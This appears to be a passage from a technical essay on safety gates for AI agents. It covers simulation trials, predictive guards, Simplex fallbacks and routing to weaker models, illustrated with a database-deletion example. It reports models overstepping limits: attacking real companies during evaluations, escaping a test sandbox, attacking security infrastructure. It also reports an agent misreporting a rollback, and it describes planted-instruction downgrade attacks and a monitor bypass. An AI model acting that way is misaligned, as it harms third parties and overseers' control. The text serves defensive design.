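In a dry run, a tool works out what it would change, reports the plan and stops. For the delete command, the gate can instead query the same address for the matching rows and the database's name. This takes little work, and because it reads the real system, it doesn't need a copy that could be out of date. But the plan contains only what the tool's author thought to include. Deleting a customer's row may automatically delete the customer's bookings, and a query that lists the matching customers won't show that. The operator also has to verify that a supposed dry run changes nothing. The "migrate diff" command in Antipov's account sounds like a dry run, but it emptied a production database.

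A snapshot trial runs the real command on a copy of the database. The gate makes the copy, redirects the command to it, and compares the copy before and after the command runs. The comparison includes the bookings that the dry run missed. The gate has to copy whichever database the command's address currently leads to, because that may not be the test database. If the gate always copies the test database, the trial will remove old test records as the developer wanted, but the real command may then delete the customers' records.

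When a system is impractical to copy, such as a bank's, a language model can imitate it. The agent writes a tool call, the imitating model writes a plausible result, and the agent continues from there, while another model judges the session. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, used this method to find weaknesses in agents before deployment. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolEmu as having 144 cases that cover unintended risks, such as those from an underspecified request. Later researchers also used ToolEmu's tools to train gates.

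The fourth kind is a learned model that predicts an action's effects without running anything. It may be a general language model prompted for the task or a smaller model trained for it. Its output can be a description of the next state, a list of broken rules or, as in DreamGuard, a set of numbers from which the gate computes a score. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies such predictions to agents that operate phone apps, where one mistaken action can be irreversible.

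For the delete command, the important difference between these methods is where they get their information. A dry run or a snapshot can show which database the address leads to. An imitated environment might report "1,204 rows deleted" whichever database it is, and a learned predictor can't reliably identify the database unless its input includes that information. Imitated environments and learned predictors are more useful when the session already contains the relevant facts and the hard part is working out their consequences.

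### How much a clean trial lowers the risk

Suppose that the delete command has a 5% chance of being harmful, and that the trial flags 95% of harmful commands and 2% of harmless ones. Of 10,000 such commands, 500 are harmful, and the trial flags 475 of them, along with 190 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The other 9,335 commands get a clean result, and 25 of them are harmful. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of harm from 5% to about 0.3%, and a flag raises it to about 71%.

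In general, if $p$ is the prior probability of harm, $d$ the share of harmful actions that the trial detects and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags,

$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)},\qquad \Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p=0.05$ and $f=0.02$, the results for several detection rates are:

| Harmful actions detected | Probability of harm after a clean trial | After a flag |
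|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.71 |
| 81% | 0.010 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.016 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.026 | 0.57 |

With the invented costs used earlier (100 for a harmful deletion, 10 for a blocked harmless one and 1 for a question to a perfect reviewer), the gate may run a command without asking only if the probability of harm is below 0.01. A clean result gets the command below a threshold $t$ when

$$d > 1-(1-f)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p},$$

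which here means a detection rate above about 81%.

A trial that detects 70% of harmful commands is therefore worthless to this gate. The gate still has to ask the developer after a clean result, and it also has to ask after a flag, when the probability of harm is 0.65. It would ask just as often without the trial, although the list of deleted rows may help the developer to answer. A trial that detects 95% reduces the number of questions. Without it, the gate asks about every command, for a loss of 1 per command. With it, the gate asks about the 6.65% of commands that the trial flags and runs the rest, for an expected loss of 0.07 from questions plus 0.25 from missed harm. This trial is therefore worthwhile if running it adds less than about two-thirds of the loss from asking a question.

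The gate should still ask a perfect reviewer about a flagged command, which is at 0.71. But if the reviewer catches only 89% of harmful actions, the gate should block anything above 0.43, including the flagged command, without asking.

A second trial can help the weaker detector, but how much depends on whether both trials make the same errors. If their errors are independent, two clean results lower the probability of harm to about 0.005, but it stays at 0.016 if both trials miss the same commands. To get below 0.01, the second trial has to detect at least 39% of the harmful commands that the first one missed. A second snapshot of the same wrong database will detect none of them, and a second prediction from the same model may not do much better. Looking up the server's identity is a better second check, since it can succeed where the first check failed.

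The detection rate is also hard to establish. If an operator tries 50 commands known to be harmful and the trial detects 45, the estimated rate is 90%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so the result is not enough to show that the rate exceeds 81%.

### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictor for agents that operate a computer. In the motivating example, an agent changes the computer's main Python version to get a project running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

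Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, up to seven earlier steps and a list of safety policies. The model predicts in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the task later, for example whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. It then names the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action, which makes SafePred a retry gate. SafePred doesn't simulate later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider such long predictions unreliable.

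The researchers tested their guard on a GPT-4o agent with two benchmarks. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks, and WASP covers instructions that an attacker has planted on websites. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard by some of the same researchers, judges actions without predicting their consequences.

| Guard | OS-Harm: complied with policy | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied with policy | WASP: completed |
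|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did better than both alternatives on every measure, and it is unusual for a gate to increase the number of completed tasks. However, the experiment provides much weaker evidence that prediction helps. Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as short-term risks, and HarmonyGuard achieved most of the same gain in compliance there without prediction. The long-term risks are all in OS-Harm, where the percentages imply 44 such tasks. The agent complied with policy in 41 of them without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred, so the evidence for better handling of long-term risk is a difference of three tasks.

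The completion figure for those tasks also seems to be wrong. The published table gives 35%, which is the rate for all of OS-Harm and doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 44. The other figures imply 11 of 44, or 25%. That is only one more task than the unguarded agent completed, so almost all of the improvement in completion appears to come from the short-term tasks.

SafePred's policies came from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, an advantage that a deployed gate may lack. SafePred used 86% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the unguarded agent, and average latency nearly tripled. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller predictor with eight billion parameters. It achieved 94% compliance on OS-Harm with 23% of tasks completed, but its training examples also came from OS-Harm.

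In a separate test, SafePred labelled recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe steps. The paper doesn't report the share of unsafe steps detected, which the calculation above needs. With 4.5% false flags, a clean result in the running example justifies running the delete command only if the detection rate is at least about 82%. The two published figures are compatible with that rate only if at least 35% of the labelled steps were unsafe. If only 20% were, SafePred detected about 71% of them, which is too low to justify running the command despite the high accuracy.

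### SafeMCP

SafeMCP can remove tools from an agent's list as well as block its actions. It runs on a server that supplies tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software. When the agent proposes a tool call, an eight-billion-parameter model predicts the next state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. If the state is unsafe, the server blocks the call and returns an error. Otherwise the server runs the call and updates the tool list, leaving out any tool that the model predicts would cause irreversible harm from the new state. For example, after the coding agent connected to a production database, the server could remove the deletion tool but keep the tools for reading.

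Wang and colleagues first trained the model to predict the next state and later unsafe steps. They then gave it 2,000 worked examples of the reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct safety labels and correctly removed tools. On ToolEmu, the results with four agents were as follows, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with it | Usefulness without it | Usefulness with it |
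|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Safety rose sharply for all four agents. Usefulness fell only slightly, except for Claude, the only agent that was useful in more than a quarter of cases to begin with.

Training on prediction seems to have helped, since the safety score with GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.98 to 0.80 without that first stage. But the stage also trained the model to identify unsafe steps directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting states. In one published failure, the model's prediction overlooked that a search for a guest had returned an ambiguous result. When the model later checked the concrete action, it blocked the email that would have sent the guest's access history to the wrong person.

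GPT-4o simulated the environment for these tests, and the training data also used tools from ToolEmu. The test instructions were new, but the results mainly show that one language model can predict what another will write about a tool's effects. Real software may behave differently. On Agent-SafetyBench, for which the model had no specific training, the average safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%, still well below the 99% that the same agent reached on ToolEmu.

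Prediction can be cheap. The ToolEmu runs cost \$2.42 without a guard and \$1.50 with SafeMCP, because the agent took 382 steps instead of 584 and the guard cost only about two cents. Some of the saving may reflect work the agent didn't do.

### An independent test of predictive guards

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general method with newer models. In one condition the agent could ask for a prediction and ignore it. In another, a gate checked eligible actions and sent the risky ones back for revision. Their benchmarks covered digital workflows, with a score from 0 to 100 for staying within limits on tools and data, and simulated household tasks. Each agent's own model also made the predictions. The table compares no prediction with the gate:

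| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The paper's title fits the household tasks, where only one agent improved. In digital workflows, which are closer to the coding agent's job, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents, though task completion fell for three. Optional advice was less effective. It lowered workflow safety for two of the four agents, and GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the household tasks. The gate also used 6.3 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent in workflows and 3.2 times as many in household tasks.

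A predictive gate can raise an agent's safety score without making accurate predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the feedback to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, the workflow safety score rose by another 3.5 points while completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7, because an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Tests of a predictive gate should therefore include a version with meaningless predictions, to measure how much of the benefit comes from interruption alone.

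In another condition, a snapshot trial, they restored the current state in a separate sandbox, ran the proposed action there and checked the result. With the Qwen agent, this scored lower than the ordinary predictions, with 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion against 85.1 and 82.4. Running an action shows what it changes, but the gate still has to detect whether the change is harmful, and a harmless step can lead to a harmful one later. Looking further ahead didn't solve this. In separate tests on recorded sessions, several of the seven predictors detected far fewer risks beyond the next action, even where their overall accuracy held steady.

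One agent also used a forecast of zero risk as a reason to go ahead without checking further. If the coding agent would otherwise have looked up the address, a forecast that wrongly showed no risk could make the deletion more likely.

### People outside the copy and changes after the trial

A trial on a copy of a database can show what happens to the records, but not how the change affects customers. If PocketOS had tried its deletion on a snapshot, it would have seen an empty volume, but not the rental firms that could no longer look up their bookings. Simulation misses even more with an email. A simulated mail server can confirm the recipient and the attachment, but the harm depends on what the recipient does next. Likewise, no sandbox trial could have shown that other participants would build on the pull request that OpenAI's model opened. For such actions, the gate can use the trial to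 check the content and the destination, but it should base the severity score on something else.

The real system can also change between the trial and the execution. For instance, a colleague might redirect the address to production. A clean result may then no longer hold, just as an approval may not. Suppose a relevant change happens once every 20 hours on average, and one change in ten makes the command harmful. Waiting ten minutes after a clean trial adds about 0.0008 to the probability of harm. Waiting eight hours adds about 0.033, more than three times the threshold of 0.01.

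The simplest remedy is to make the approval conditional on the facts established in the trial. The gate records the server's identity and the list of rows, checks them again immediately before the real command runs, and blocks the command if either has changed. It should also replace the changeable address with the fixed identity of the server it examined, because the address could otherwise point to a different server after the second check.

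With some databases, the gate can run the deletion on the real system as a transaction, inspect the result, and then confirm or cancel it. This removes the delay between trial and execution, since both are the same operation. However, the database may lock the affected rows while it waits, so the live website could stall if the decision goes to a developer who is away. The gate also cannot undo effects outside the database, such as an automatic email sent in the meantime.

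### When the simulation is not sealed

If the gate copies the whole project into a sandbox, it also copies the settings that contain the database's address. A "simulated" deletion can then wipe the real database if the sandbox has a network connection. Fully cutting off that connection makes the command fail instead, which shows that the address points outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when the people running a simulation wrongly believe it is isolated from the internet. In these tests, a Claude model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied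 the test environment.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model couldn't reach the fictional target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, the model published a malicious package in the public Python package index, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application.

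The network path was open, so the models didn't have to break out. Telling them that they were in a simulation didn't isolate them, and it probably made the consequences worse, because they took real systems for part of the exercise. One model noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then concluded that it wasn't. Anthropic lists checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs live among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody noticed until the review in July.

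A gate's trial is usually less risky than these tests because it may run only one known command, whereas the models in the evaluations were told to attack and could take many steps. But the operator can apply the same precautions. Before each trial, a small program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address and the production database, and the trial should start only if both attempts fail. The operator should also remove passwords and access tokens from the copy. A model may still escape a closed network, as OpenAI's models did when they got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

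If the trial lets the agent continue for several steps, the operator also has to decide what to tell the agent about the simulation. If the agent believes nothing is real, it may take risks that it would avoid in production, which produces false flags. An agent that has learned to treat odd-looking systems as simulations may make the more dangerous mistake of treating the real system as one. Trying only the exact command avoids both problems but misses any harm that arises later.

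### Acting first and undoing afterwards

A system can also let an action run, check what happened and reverse it if necessary, rather than predict its effects. *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that runs the actions of language models, calls this "post-facto" validation. It lets the user undo an action and adds damage confinement, which limits the harm if something goes wrong. *GoEX* argues for checking afterwards because the user can then judge actual effects rather than proposed code. Some later designs, such as *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, treat reversible calls differently from irreversible ones.

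Which approach is cheaper depends mostly on how reliably somebody notices and reverses a mistake. Let $s$ be the cost of a trial, $r$ the share of harmful actions that are reversed in time, and $u$ the cost of each reversal, including any disruption before it. With $p$, $d$ and $L$ as before, and ignoring false flags, the expected costs are

$$\text{simulate first: } s+p(1-d)L,\qquad \text{act and undo: } p\,[\,ru+(1-r)L\,].$$

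If $p=0.05$, $L=100$, $d=0.95$, $s=0.2$ and $u=5$, simulating first has an expected loss of 0.45. Acting and undoing has an expected loss of about 0.30 if the developer reverses 99% of mistakes in time, which makes it the better choice. If the developer reverses only 80%, its expected loss rises to 1.20. The two options are equal when $r$ is about 96%.

Acting first therefore suits edits to files under version control, where the earlier version is still available, the developer will look at the result anyway and nobody else has used it yet. It also suits systems too large or complicated to copy faithfully, as long as the undo works. Simulating first is better when the effect would be permanent or would do damage before anyone noticed, as in an overnight clean-up. Neither is much use for an email that discloses a secret, because a simulation can't show how the reader will react and an undo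 can't remove what the reader has learned.

An undo needs testing as much as a sandbox does. Replit's agent told its user that a rollback would fail when it would have worked, and an agent could as easily say that a rollback will work when it won't. Restoring an entire database can also lose data. If the developer restores this morning's copy in the afternoon, the deleted customer records come back, but every booking made since the morning disappears.

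The two approaches work well together for the old test records. A dry run lists the rows to be deleted and identifies the server. The gate then replaces the deletion with a command that marks those rows as deleted and hides them, and a separate job permanently removes them after 48 hours. If a customer's record turns out to be missing before then, the developer can use the list to restore that row without affecting the new bookings.

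## Degraded and restricted modes

An agent that hides old test records for 48 hours, instead of deleting them at once, can do most of its job with little power to cause harm. A gate can limit a whole task in the same way, either by handing the task to a simpler controller (degraded mode) or by taking permissions away from the agent (restricted mode).

For the delete command, the degraded mode could be a fixed clean-up script that a developer wrote and tested beforehand. The script's password works only on the test server, so it can't reach production. The script can't do anything its author didn't foresee, so if the test records have moved to a new table, it deletes nothing. In restricted mode, the agent might keep only read access, or it might also be able to mark records for deletion but not remove them.

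A restricted mode makes sense when the operator trusts the agent in general but doubts a particular action. The agent can still work on the problem, and with read access it can look up the server's name, the fact the gate lacks. But if someone has planted instructions in a file the agent read, the agent may still follow them with whatever permissions it has left. Read-only access to the database doesn't stop it from posting customers' records in a public channel. A degraded mode takes the agent's judgement out of the task, so it is the better choice when the agent may be confused or compromised.

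### The Simplex architecture

Degraded mode comes from control engineering, where Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) set out the standard design. Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008) describes this design as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The Boeing 777, a well-known example, normally uses sophisticated flight-control software and has a simpler backup controller based on that of the older 747.

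At each check, the capable controller proposes an action, and a decision module works out the possible outcomes. If the fallback could handle all of them, the action runs. Otherwise the fallback takes over. This design requires verifying the fallback and the decision module, but not proving that the capable controller is safe, which may be impossible.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the two terms needed to state the exact rule. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable states are a subset $R$ of the admissible ones such that if the fallback takes over in any state in $R$, the system stays in $R$. A car heading towards a wall at 50 km/h from one metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because braking can't stop the car in time.

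Let $\text{Reach}_\Delta(x,a)$ be the set of all states that the system might enter before the next check, a time $\Delta$ away, if it is in state $x$ and takes action $a$. The rule is

$$\text{run } a \iff \text{Reach}_\Delta(x,a) \subseteq R.$$

If the system starts in $R$, every action that passes this test leaves it in $R$. When an action fails the test, the fallback takes over from a state in $R$ and can keep the system safe.

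Suppose a delivery robot is 7 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per second. Its fallback is to brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 4 metres to stop. The decision module checks the robot every half second. If the robot proposes to hold its speed, it will be 5 metres from the wall at the next check and will still need 4 metres to stop, so it may proceed. If it proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², it will be 4.88 metres from the wall and will need 5.06 metres to stop, so the fallback has to brake now.

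A common shortcut checks only the present state. The designer shrinks $R$ by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the interval is, and the fallback takes over whenever the system leaves the smaller set. If the robot's maximum acceleration is 1 m/s², this method would make it brake at 7 metres even when it only proposed to hold its speed. The shortcut needs less computation but interrupts more harmless actions.

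Engineers call the wider family of such designs runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground by falling back on a preset roll and pull-up. The survey also reports disagreement about how much of the system needs verification. Some heavily verify the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic so that certifiers can accept an unverified main controller. Others assume nothing about the fallback's safety.

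The second position can work if the gate verifies each concrete plan. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes "black-box" designs that verify a candidate sequence of commands while the system runs. If the verification takes too long, they use a stored sequence known to be safe. Similarly, an operator who can't verify a clean-up script for every database could verify the list of rows the script is about to delete.

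Either way, the guarantee fails if the gate or the fallback stops working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A fault in the operating system can crash the decision module or the fallback, leaving the physical system unprotected. The same could happen if the gate and the clean-up script ran on the coding agent's own machine and the agent filled the disk.

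### Recoverable states in software

For a software agent, a state is recoverable if the fallback can still undo the changes. The gate may run the delete command if the fallback could restore the records at the next check, whichever database the address points to. If both databases keep deleted rows for 48 hours and the next check falls within that time, the gate allows the command. If production doesn't keep deleted rows, the gate blocks the command, even if the chance that it hits production is one in a thousand. The rule depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it needs no estimate of $p$ or $L$, but it also stops many actions that would have turned out well.

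The safety constraint needs careful wording. Suppose it requires that every production record either exist or be restorable. An agent could delete all the backups without violating this constraint, because the live records would still exist. The gate would then have to block every deletion of a live record, and a disk failure would lose everything. To protect against disk failures too, the constraint must require two copies of each record.

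A safety margin around the current state can protect a robot, which moves only a short distance in half a second, but it doesn't help when one command can empty a database. The gate has to examine each command before it runs. Scripts are harder to handle because a single tool call can start thousands of operations with no check between them. The gate could try to predict all their effects, or it could remove permissions until the agent can undo anything the script is able to do. By removing permissions, restricted mode shrinks the set of reachable states, $\text{Reach}_\Delta(x,a)$, whereas Simplex leaves that set unchanged and switches controllers.

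OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a restricted mode of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the default sandbox has no network access and limits file edits to the current project. The card warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. A command to delete a database on another server would fail in this sandbox. But the developer can approve running a blocked command with full access, so the outcome depends on whether they check the database's address first. The sandbox also allows the agent to delete the project's own files.

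### When a fallback is worth having

The earlier formulas for thresholds can include a fallback. Let $q$ be the share of a harmless action's benefit that the fallback loses, and $k$ the share of a harmful action's loss that still occurs under it. With $p$, $L$ and $B$ as before, the expected cost of using the fallback is

$$(1-p)\,qB + p\,kL.$$

The gate should let the original action run, or block it, when

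$$\text{run: } p < \frac{qB}{qB+(1-k)L}, \qquad \text{block: } p > \frac{(1-q)B}{(1-q)B+kL},$$

and use the fallback in between. There is room between these thresholds only if $q+k<1$. Whether a fallback is worth having therefore doesn't depend on $L$ or $B$ at all. It has to preserve a larger share of the benefit than the share of the harm that it lets through.

With the same invented costs as before ($L=100$, $B=10$), and with invented values of $q$ and $k$, the thresholds for four fallbacks are:

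| Fallback | $q$ | $k$ | Run the original below | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script on the test copy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.020 | never |
| Read-only access | 0.9 | 0 | 0.083 | never |
| Mark now, remove after 48 hours | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.64 |
| A model that prevents half the harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.14 |

Without a fallback, the gate would switch from running the command to blocking it at a 9.1% probability of harm. A fallback that prevents all the harm is always at least as good as a hard block, because it preserves some of the benefit. But read-only access preserves so little of the benefit that, at a 5% probability of harm, running the command has a lower expected loss (5) than restricting the agent to read-only access (8.55). This changes if the agent uses its read access to look up the server, since the gate can then score the command again with the missing fact.

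The table leaves out the option of asking the developer. At 5%, the script has an expected loss of 1.9, compared with 1 for asking a perfect reviewer and 5.3 for asking a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions. Fallbacks are therefore most useful when no competent reviewer is available, such as during an overnight clean-up.

### Returning to normal operation

Traditional Simplex systems often leave the fallback in control permanently. This is safe, but one false alarm can end an agent's useful work for the day. A gate that returns control too readily can switch modes repeatedly. Suppose it restricts the agent at a risk score of 0.60 or above, and five successive scores are 0.58, 0.62, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.57. The gate switches modes four times, although the risk has hardly changed. Each switch can interrupt work in progress, and the agent regains its full permissions twice.

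Separate thresholds for entry and exit prevent this. If $s_t$ is the score at step $t$ and $m_t$ the mode, the rule might be

$$m_t=\begin{cases}\text{restricted} & \text{if } s_t\ge 0.60\\ \text{normal} & \text{if } s_t<0.40\\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With the same five scores, the mode now changes once, at 0.62, and stays restricted. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving restricted mode should be wider than the score's ordinary fluctuations. If it is much wider, an agent whose score settles at 0.5 may stay restricted indefinitely, while an agent with the same score and no earlier alarm works normally.

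A minimum time in the fallback, called a dwell time, serves a similar purpose. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module uses one to make sure that the system has stabilised under the fallback before switching back to the capable controller.

Neither method is enough if the restriction itself lowers the score. A read-only agent can propose only harmless calls, so its score soon drops below 0.40. The gate then restores its permissions, and the agent proposes the same delete command again. A monitor like Dhodapkar and Pishori's has the opposite problem. Two of the three parts of its risk state can never fall, so the agent may never qualify to return. A better exit condition depends on why the gate restricted the agent. If the reason was that nobody knew where the address pointed, the gate should restore the permissions once someone has found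 out.

When a safety classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, a less capable model answers and stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that the switch may recur because the flagged request is still part of the conversation, and suggests editing the request first. For developers who enable fallbacks on Anthropic's API, *Refusals and fallback* says that later requests in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again.

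### Routing requests to a less capable model

AI providers use degraded mode mainly against misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then judges whether they involve harmful or high-risk activity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI reroutes some flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in this area, and users can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

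The reasoning model's error rates help explain why OpenAI might prefer this to a plain refusal. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 88.8% of the high-risk responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were high-risk. A hard block would have denied an answer in the other three-quarters of flagged cases, while a fallback gives a somewhat weaker answer. In the notation above, routing lowers $q$, so OpenAI can flag requests at a lower probability of harm. But someone who evades the monitor keeps access to the capable model. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a single message format that got around the monitor for a wide range of harmful requests, though it needed repeated attempts.

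Anthropic chooses a fallback model based on the subject of the request. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 pass flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. Some requests get no fallback, and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 refuse outright any attempt to extract their internal reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

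Fable 5's launch also shows how a broad fallback can make a model less useful. Anthropic chose to start with a classifier that caught almost all biology questions, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Retraining the classifier in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). How much a user loses to a fallback depends heavily on their needs. Someone who asks what a blood test means probably loses little when Opus 5 answers, but a professional drug developer loses much of what makes Fable 5 valuable, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for that work.

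Users also need to know about the switch. At first, Anthropic made Fable 5 secretly give worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. After strong criticism, it replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. With a coding agent, secrecy could be dangerous, because a developer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote half of a database migration may review it less carefully.

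OpenAI relies less on rerouting for its later models. For GPT-5.6, it initially ran extra checks on flagged requests (a form of slow review) and let users retry with a faster, less capable model, according to an earlier version of its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. A later version no longer mentions that option. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that API users can now temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds.

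GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has something closer to a restricted mode. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how it refuses a broader range of requests from users whom OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk. Astra's full ability remains available for everything else. However, this limit comes from the model's training, so a successful jailbreak could remove it, unlike a limit imposed by withholding a password or closing a network port.

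### Why a weaker model may be a worse fallback

Routing to a less capable model reduces misuse because the weaker model doesn't know how to do the most harmful things. But the delete command requires no rare skill. The danger is that the agent doesn't check the address, and a weaker model may be less likely to do so. In Shang and colleagues' tests, general open-weight models acted unsafely more often than frontier models, even where a safe way to fulfil the request existed. For accidents of this kind, $k$ could therefore be above 1, which would make the fallback worse than no gate.

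OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggests the same. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether models facing very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. OpenAI was testing its own new product, but the results give an operator a reason not to use Sol as Astra's fallback when the concern is unauthorised action.

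Attackers could also exploit the switch. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. An attacker could in principle plant text about malware in a project file to force the switch, and add instructions that the weaker model is more likely to follow. Computer security calls this a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two systems use an older, weaker form of encryption. When a gate detects possible planted instructions, it should remove permissions, whether or not it also changes models.

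Information can also get lost in the handover. If Anthropic's classifier stops a streamed answer partway, the fallback model receives the text written so far but not the first model's reasoning or tool calls. If the first model had worked out that the address needed checking but hadn't yet written this in its answer, the second would have to work it out again. If the fallback model is overloaded, the interface returns the original refusal, so a sudden rise in flagged requests can turn a degraded mode into a hard block.

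### Graded responses and tiered permissions

Some designs have a whole series of modes. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, defines five responses to a request: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points to safe alternatives, internal review, and an incident process that requires outside authorisation. For each response $g$, SAGE calculates a cautious estimate of the catastrophic risk,

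$$K(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\bar C(g) + \varepsilon\, C_{\max}(g),$$

where $\bar C(g)$ is the expected loss according to the system's own probabilities, $C_{\max}(g)$ is the worst possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ represents how far those probabilities may be wrong. SAGE excludes every response whose risk exceeds a fixed ceiling. Among the rest, it chooses the one that does least damage through denied help, lost privacy, review work and delay. If no response is under the ceiling, it chooses the one with the lowest $K$.

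Suppose there is a 1% chance that a request is part of an attack, in which case a full answer would cause the maximum loss of 1. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the cautious estimate is $0.95\times0.01+0.05\times1$, or about 0.06, so a ceiling of 0.05 rules out the full answer. If a limited answer could cause a loss of at most 0.2, its estimate is about 0.012, and SAGE may give it. With this $\varepsilon$, the estimate for a response that could cause the maximum loss is never below the ceiling, however harmless the request looks.

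Another rule sends a request to review if the two lowest-risk responses have nearly the same $K$. Refusing and reviewing probably both carry almost no catastrophic risk, so this rule could send nearly everything to review unless the operator makes the required gap extremely small. The accompanying experiment doesn't show whether this would happen, because it compared the answers of ten models without tools and did not test how well SAGE chooses among its responses.

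Tiered permissions grade the agent's access instead. In the pattern that AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes, each agent has a trust score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions:

| Trust score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0–40 | Read and list only |
| 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
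| 91–100 | Anything, with an audit afterwards |

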